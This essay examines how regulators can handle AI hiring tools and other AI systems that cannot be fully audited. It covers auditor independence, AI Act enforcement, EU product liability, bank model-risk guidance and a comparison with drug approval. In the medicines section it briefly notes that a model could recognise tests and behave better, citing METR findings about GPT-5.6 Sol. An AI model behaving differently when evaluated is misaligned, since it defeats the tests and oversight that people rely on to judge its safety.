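California and Virginia have begun with accreditation. According to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on such bills, California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone else from offering AI audits. A companion law, SB 813, starts work on standards. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors. The group compares AI auditors with accountancy firms, which stake their reputations on their clients' accounts, and mentions Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. Andersen was licensed and had an excellent reputation, but investors still lost their money. A register helps mainly because an authority can remove bad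 auditors from it, which requires someone to inspect the auditors' work.

In 2002, the US Congress responded to Enron by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them. Manheim and colleagues want standards boards for AI audits. New York's Comptroller accidentally showed the value of such boards by rechecking 32 audits that the city had already reviewed. An AI oversight board could recheck a random sample of audits every year and rerun some of the tests. It would need technical staff, who are scarce and expensive, but far fewer than the audits themselves require.

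How auditors are paid may matter most. Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron in 2000 than from auditing it. American law now bars auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients, but the client still pays for the audit. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and pay it with a fee collected from the company.

There is good evidence for this from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted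 less. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much the change in payment alone achieved. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI system, though comparing selection rates between groups is not much harder.

Solarova and colleagues mention state-funded audit bodies and rotation between firms as other ways to reduce auditors' dependence. The case of X shows that rotation needs a fixed schedule, because a company that can change auditors whenever it likes can replace a critical one. A better rule would set the term at, say, three years and allow dismissal only with the regulator's consent.

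The last proposal is to protect independent researchers' access. Journalists and investors were able to question Enron before it collapsed partly because it had to publish its accounts. Gerchick and colleagues similarly want AI audits published in a standard format and kept in a central archive. They found that some employers had replaced last year's audit with a new one at the same web address, which destroyed the public record. The city also relied on outsiders, since the 32 companies it reviewed came from lists by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union.

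Cornell's students sent no job applications because applying could have had adverse consequences for them, so they missed any notice that employers send only to applicants. A law could allow registered researchers to submit a limited number of test applications without risking a lawsuit. The Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a right to certain platform data.

### What a regulator can demand from the vendor and the employer

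National market surveillance authorities will enforce the AI Act's duties for hiring tools. Suppose an applicant complains in April 2028 about a rejection on 14 March, four days after the language model changed. The authority can ask for the following:

| What the authority wants | Who must provide it | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The technical file, including tests of the new model | Vendor | The file may describe only the old model |
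| The system's logs for 14 March | Vendor and employer, each for the logs it controls | Either may lawfully delete them after six months |
| Training, validation and test data | Vendor | The vendor has its own test CVs, but not the model supplier's training data |
| Source code | Vendor, only if the authority needs it and other checks have proved insufficient | The vendor has no code for the rented model |
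| Evidence that a competent person oversaw the tool | Employer | The approvals are in the personnel system |

The difficulty in the last row is that the act's retention rule covers logs the AI system generates automatically, and a list of approvals in separate personnel software may not count. The authority can still demand the list under its general powers to obtain documents and inspect premises, but the employer might not have been obliged to keep it. A regulator could close this gap by stating in guidance that approvals belong in the system's log.

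A vendor without a technical file is in breach even if the tool treated no one unfairly. The authority can order the vendor to correct the breach and, if the vendor doesn't, restrict the tool or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1 per cent. Small companies face the lower of the two amounts in each case.

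If the log is missing, the authority can penalise an unlawful loss of records, but it has to leave the discrimination claim undecided. The applicant may have a better chance in court. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of Galina Meister, a rejected job applicant, that an employer's refusal to disclose any information about its decision can help to establish a presumption of discrimination, which the employer then has to rebut. A judge might take a similar view of an employer that had deleted its records, though Meister's case concerned a refusal to disclose information, not a loss of records.

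## Regulating a system that cannot be audited

When records are missing, an authority can't determine whether a hiring tool discriminated, but it still has to decide whether employers may keep using the tool. It can ban the tool until someone can check it, or allow it only for limited uses. It can also judge the tool by its results alone, supervise the company instead, postpone the rules, or exempt the tool from them.

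*Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* claims that a requirement nobody can check will not protect people effectively, and concludes that developers must design AI systems to be regulatable if those systems are to be regulated. These options test the first claim, which is too strong if any of them protects people without an audit.

### Refusing or licensing the system

Refusal makes the most sense when the harm would be irreversible, because compensation can't undo it. Refusal also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the system best and loses money until the evidence exists. Nannini and colleagues come close to this position when they conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements.

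In July 2026 the European Union added a conditional ban of this sort to the AI Act. Providers may not sell systems intended to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers any other system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely.

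An inspector can test an image generator against a ban on certain images by trying a few hundred prompts, without knowing how the model works. The ban is practical because people can recognise a forbidden image when they see one. A similar ban on unfair hiring tools would be much harder to apply, because a single unfair rejection looks just like a fair one.

The best objection to refusal is that whatever replaces the system may be no easier to audit. Recruiters keep no log of why they put a CV aside, and nobody can rerun a recruiter's decision with a different name on the CV. If the employer had to stop using its tool, reading 2,000 applications a day at five minutes each would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working full-time. A smaller team would probably read the first few hundred and ignore the rest. But unlike a biased recruiter, who affects one employer's applicants, a biased tool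 can reject the same people at every company that buys it.

Refusing a licence "until the system can be checked" may also mean refusing it indefinitely. Without standards or competent assessors, even the vendor of an excellent tool can't earn a licence.

### Narrowing the permitted use

A regulator can instead keep an unchecked system out of decisions where a mistake would do serious harm. Bank regulators accept this approach for ordinary statistical models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), a bank with an urgent need may use a model before it finishes validating the model. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations, and either limit its use or monitor it more closely.

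*Super Intelligence* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, wrote this framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI, taken from an executive order. The OCC suggests classifying a system by its potential consequences, its freedom to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents.

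EU law lets providers test high-risk AI systems in real conditions before they go on the market. It first allowed this for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and now also allows it for AI in regulated products, subject to safeguards. Providers can also join a regulatory sandbox, in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a new system under an agreed plan.

A sensible limit on the hiring tool would let it invite applicants to an interview but not reject anyone. Recruiters would then have to read the roughly 1,400 applications a day that the tool now rejects, which would take 15 people. They should record their own decision before they see the tool's score, since otherwise they may just confirm it. Within a month the employer could compare the tool's decisions with the recruiters' in tens of thousands of cases, and an auditor could use the results to decide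 whether to relax the limit.

Limits tend to erode, however. A short-staffed manager may tell recruiters to reject everyone who scores below 40 without reading their CVs, and a mail server that holds unapproved rejections wouldn't prevent that. The regulator also has to know which uses are safe enough to allow. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* lists certifying such uses as a problem that still needs new research.

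### Judging the results

A regulator that can measure a harm may not need to know anything about the system that caused it. An authority could require an employer that uses an AI hiring tool to report the pass rates of men and women every quarter, and investigate any large gap, whatever model the tool runs on. Liability applies the same idea to individual cases by making the responsible company pay for the damage. Like any performance rule, it lets companies choose their own precautions.

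The usual weakness of liability is that the victim has to prove her case with evidence that the company holds. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products tries to correct this. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to show that the maker was careless.

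Suppose an AI system that monitors patients on a hospital ward fails to raise an alarm, and a patient suffers brain damage. Her claim could go like this:

1. She presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the court orders the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has.
2. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the system was defective. It does the same if she shows that the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this type of damage.
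3. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
4. If the maker discloses everything but the case is still too complex to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes the rest.
5. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

The European Union adds in the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, that a product counts as breaking a safety rule if it can't log its operation where the law requires it to. A missing log, which leads to the verdict "undecidable" in an audit, can therefore help the patient win in court. The patient also doesn't have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make her case hard to prove. Nor does she need to know whether the fault lay in the maker's own code or in a model it rented,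 because the maker is liable for components it integrated. These rules make it expensive to build a system that nobody can check.

But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the maker's disposal, and the recital on logging concerns products that can't keep a log, so a maker whose system kept a log and then deleted it might escape both rules. The patient could still argue that her case had become too difficult to prove. The AI Act's logging duty won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, so until then a patient would have to find a logging duty in some other law.

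A maker can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge of the time. This defence could help the maker of a system that nobody understands. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts will have to reconcile the defence with the recitals. Member states may also abolish the defence for particular types of product.

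The 2024 Product Liability Directive (PLD) does almost nothing for a rejected job applicant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but discrimination and purely financial loss don't by themselves give a right to compensation. The EU has also withdrawn its separate proposal for an AI liability directive (Bonneville, *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*). The applicant therefore depends on discrimination law, where the Meister ruling lets a court count an employer's silence against it.

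American credit law instead regulates the explanation that a lender must give. A lender that refuses credit must state specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes how this affected AI agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents settled about four in five cases on the same day, while staff had taken several days. But an internal audit found that nobody could trace the logs of the agents' tool calls to particular applicants. The agents had also been using an outdated policy and had asked some customers for checks they no longer needed.

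In one deployment, Guda and colleagues found that no agent framework by itself produced adequate evidence for each decision, so they had to build extra software to reconstruct the reasons. Their report covers only that deployment and doesn't count the affected customers, but it shows how a duty about results can create a demand for records. The legal duty remained in force even though the US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on AI and refusals in May 2025.

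The strongest objection to liability is that it works only when victims know they were harmed. A patient's family knows that no alarm sounded, but a rejected job applicant does not know that the tool never opened her CV. The responsible company must also be able to pay. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 per cent from 2021 to 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. A small vendor without cover could go bankrupt after its first serious case, and later victims would get nothing.

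### Supervising the organisation

Examining a company's procedures instead of its products suits banks particularly well, because examiners already visit them and can demand documents. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use some of their existing tools to make sure that banks' AI systems operate safely.

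The OCC's framework of November 2026 has 16 components, including accountability, testing, suppliers and recovery from failures. It begins with a defined purpose and a list of permitted actions. Examiners should assess AI within existing risk categories rather than as a separate one. If an agent approves bad loans, the bank should manage that along with its other credit risks.

The OCC's framework doesn't bind banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it doesn't establish supervisory expectations for them. Much of its wording is also tentative. For instance, a bank's controls "could" become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure grow. An examiner who finds weak controls would have to rely on other rules to demand better ones.

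This approach also relies on some auditing. Two of the 16 components are "Documentation & Auditability" and "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge", and a bank that can't reconstruct what its agent did would do badly on both. Examiners can start without a perfect record of every action, but they still need evidence that the bank's controls operate.

### Postponing the rules

The European Union explained in the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 why it deferred the high-risk duties. The technical standards were late, as were the common specifications and other guidance that could have substituted for them. Member states had also been slow to set up their authorities and their arrangements for conformity assessment. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Keeping the August 2026 date would have jeopardised the duties' "effective entry into application" and could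 have added costs that outweighed the benefit of keeping it.

The EU in effect accepted part of the precondition claim when it decided that duties shouldn't begin before companies knew how to meet them and authorities could enforce them. There is a good case for waiting, since a vendor that guessed at the requirements in 2026 might have had to redo its tests when the standards appeared.

The EU also maintains that its changes do not reduce protection. Someone whom a tool rejects in 2027 would find that hard to accept. Without the delay, the vendor would already have had a duty to test the tool for bias and build in logging. Weak enforcement would have made those duties less valuable, but some vendors would still have complied.

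The new dates also don't depend on whether the standards are ready. The Commission is supposed to have its support measures ready in time, but its guidance on monitoring systems after release isn't due until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for hiring tools. If the standards are late again, companies can make the same argument for another delay. Companies that dislike the duties benefit when the standards are late, and their experts help write those standards.

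The exemption for systems already on the market makes the delay more harmful, because it also covers identical copies that a vendor sells to new customers later. It also discourages vendors from redesigning their tools to make them fairer. The EU could have postponed the difficult duties and still required every provider to keep basic logs and name a responsible person from August 2026, since neither requires a finished standard.

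### Exempting a technology

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's copy of the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's news release repeats the exclusion. The guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and other types of AI.

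The exemption leaves banks without advice about AI agents but doesn't release them from any legal duty, because the guidance isn't enforceable for any model. A bank that ignores the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. Under the footnote, banks remain responsible for choosing suitable controls for the excluded systems.

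American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the exclusion because the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework. The exclusion also has a technical reason. SR 26-2 defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and one of its main checks is to compare those estimates with what later happened. A bank can do this with a forecast that 3 per cent of borrowers will default, but it's much less clear how to do it with an agent that answers customers' emails.

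Critics reply that the exclusion leaves bankers to work out the rules for agents themselves. It is also odd that a simple credit-scoring formula gets 12 pages of official advice, while an agent that reads the application and refuses the loan is mentioned only in a footnote. A bank might choose an agent over an older model because less guidance applies to agents, although credit law would still require the bank to give accurate reasons for each refusal.

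The exclusion may not last. In April, the agencies announced that they would ask banks for information about their use of AI. The Daily Record (2026) pointed out that such a request imposes no rules but can help agencies decide whether to act. In September, a group of attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the exclusion (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The OCC's November framework then covered much of what the exclusion had left out, at least for the OCC's own examiners. An exemption is easiest to defend as a short pause like this one, while the regulator collects evidence.

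### The comparison with medicines

Medicine is the best-known counterexample to the claim that a system must be auditable before it can be regulated. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still don't fully understand how it works. American rules allow for such drugs and require their labels to state that the mechanism is unknown. If regulators can protect patients from drugs that aren't fully understood, perhaps they can also protect people from AI systems that aren't.

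But regulators check a great deal about a drug. The company states which illness it treats and at what dose. Before the main trials begin, the company fixes the endpoint, the result that will count as success, such as fewer manic episodes within a year. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment and use a statistical rule to decide whether the difference in results is large enough. Manufacturing records for each batch show that the tablets on sale match the ones in the trial.

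| Part of auditability | Drug approval | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of how it works | Dispensable | Dispensable for comparing groups |
| Cause of one person's result | Dispensable for approval | Needed for some individual complaints |
| Purpose and measure of success, fixed beforehand | Essential | Essential |
| Proof that the product in use is the one tested | Essential | Essential, and harder to provide |
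| Record of results | Essential | Essential |

So the comparison shows that regulators can regulate a system without understanding it. It doesn't refute the claim about checking, because drug approval, like an audit, relies on a standard, a defined product, evidence and a rule for reaching a verdict. Medicine also has the same trouble explaining individual cases. A trial can show that a drug raises the risk of heart attacks without showing why a particular patient had one. The European Union's product liability directive lists both the link between a drug and an illness and the inner workings of an AI system as things that may be too difficult for a victim to prove.

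The employer could run a similar trial. Suppose 60 per cent of the applicants whom recruiters invite pass a driving test, and the employer will accept the tool if the pass rate among the tool's invitees is at most five percentage points lower. If the tool is as good as the recruiters, the trial needs about 1,500 invited applicants in each group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the tool meets this standard. The employer invites around 600 people a day, so it could fill both groups in a week by randomly assigning applications to the tool or a recruiter.

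Unlike a drug trial, which follows every patient, this trial would provide no information about applicants whom neither the tool nor the recruiters invited. The employer would also have to invite a random sample of these rejected applicants and see how many pass.

Other differences make AI harder to regulate than drugs. A tablet has the same composition next year, but the language model behind the hiring tool can change overnight, and the trial results would then describe a product that no longer exists. A model could also detect that it is being tested and behave better, which lithium can't do. METR found signs that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised some tests. Applicants also rewrite their CVs to score better with a hiring tool, whereas patients' bodies don't deliberately adapt to defeat a drug.

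Drug regulation also offers a precedent for handling products already on sale. Until 1962, American companies had to show only that a new drug was safe. Congress then began to require proof that drugs worked, and the FDA had experts review those it had approved since 1938. It found about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. The AI Act's exemption for existing systems includes no such review, so nobody will systematically find out how many of the exempt systems fail.

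### What each option still needs

The precondition claim is too strong if "checked" means a full audit of the system. A ban, a limit on use or a lawsuit can protect people when nobody can audit the system itself. But each of them depends on someone being able to check something, even if it is only whether a company sells a banned product. This table applies the options to the hiring tool:

| Option | Specified purpose | Measurable outcome | Record of events | Responsible party |
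|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or license | A definition of hiring tools that employers can't easily avoid | Only to lift the ban | Enough to discover secret use | Vendor and employer |
| Narrow the use | "May invite applicants but not reject them" | Only to relax the limit | Each rejection and who approved it | Employer |
| Set an outcome rule | The jobs it covers | Pass rates of men and women | Each applicant's sex and result | Employer |
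| Impose liability | Useful but not essential | A harm that the law recognises | Little, if the court presumes against a party without records | An employer or vendor able to pay |
| Supervise the organisation | The vendor's statement of what the tool is for | Not essential, but the finding is weak without one | Release decisions and complaints | A named manager at the vendor |
| Postpone or exempt | A definition of the exempt tools | None | None | None |

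Postponement and exemption need the least because they protect nobody by themselves. Every other option needs a responsible party, and systems built from several companies' services cause the most trouble here. If the vendor, the employer and the model's supplier can each blame another, even a presumption that strongly favours the applicant won't help much. The simplest solution is to make the employer answerable to the applicant, whichever company caused the fault, and let the employer recover what it pays from its suppliers.

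If nobody can yet audit a hiring tool, regulators should probably let it invite applicants but not reject them, and require the employer to report pass rates by sex. If an applicant complains and the employer can't produce the records, the court should presume her claim is true unless the employer proves otherwise. The employer would have to pay for about 15 recruiters under these rules, which would give it a strong reason to demand a tool that an auditor can check.
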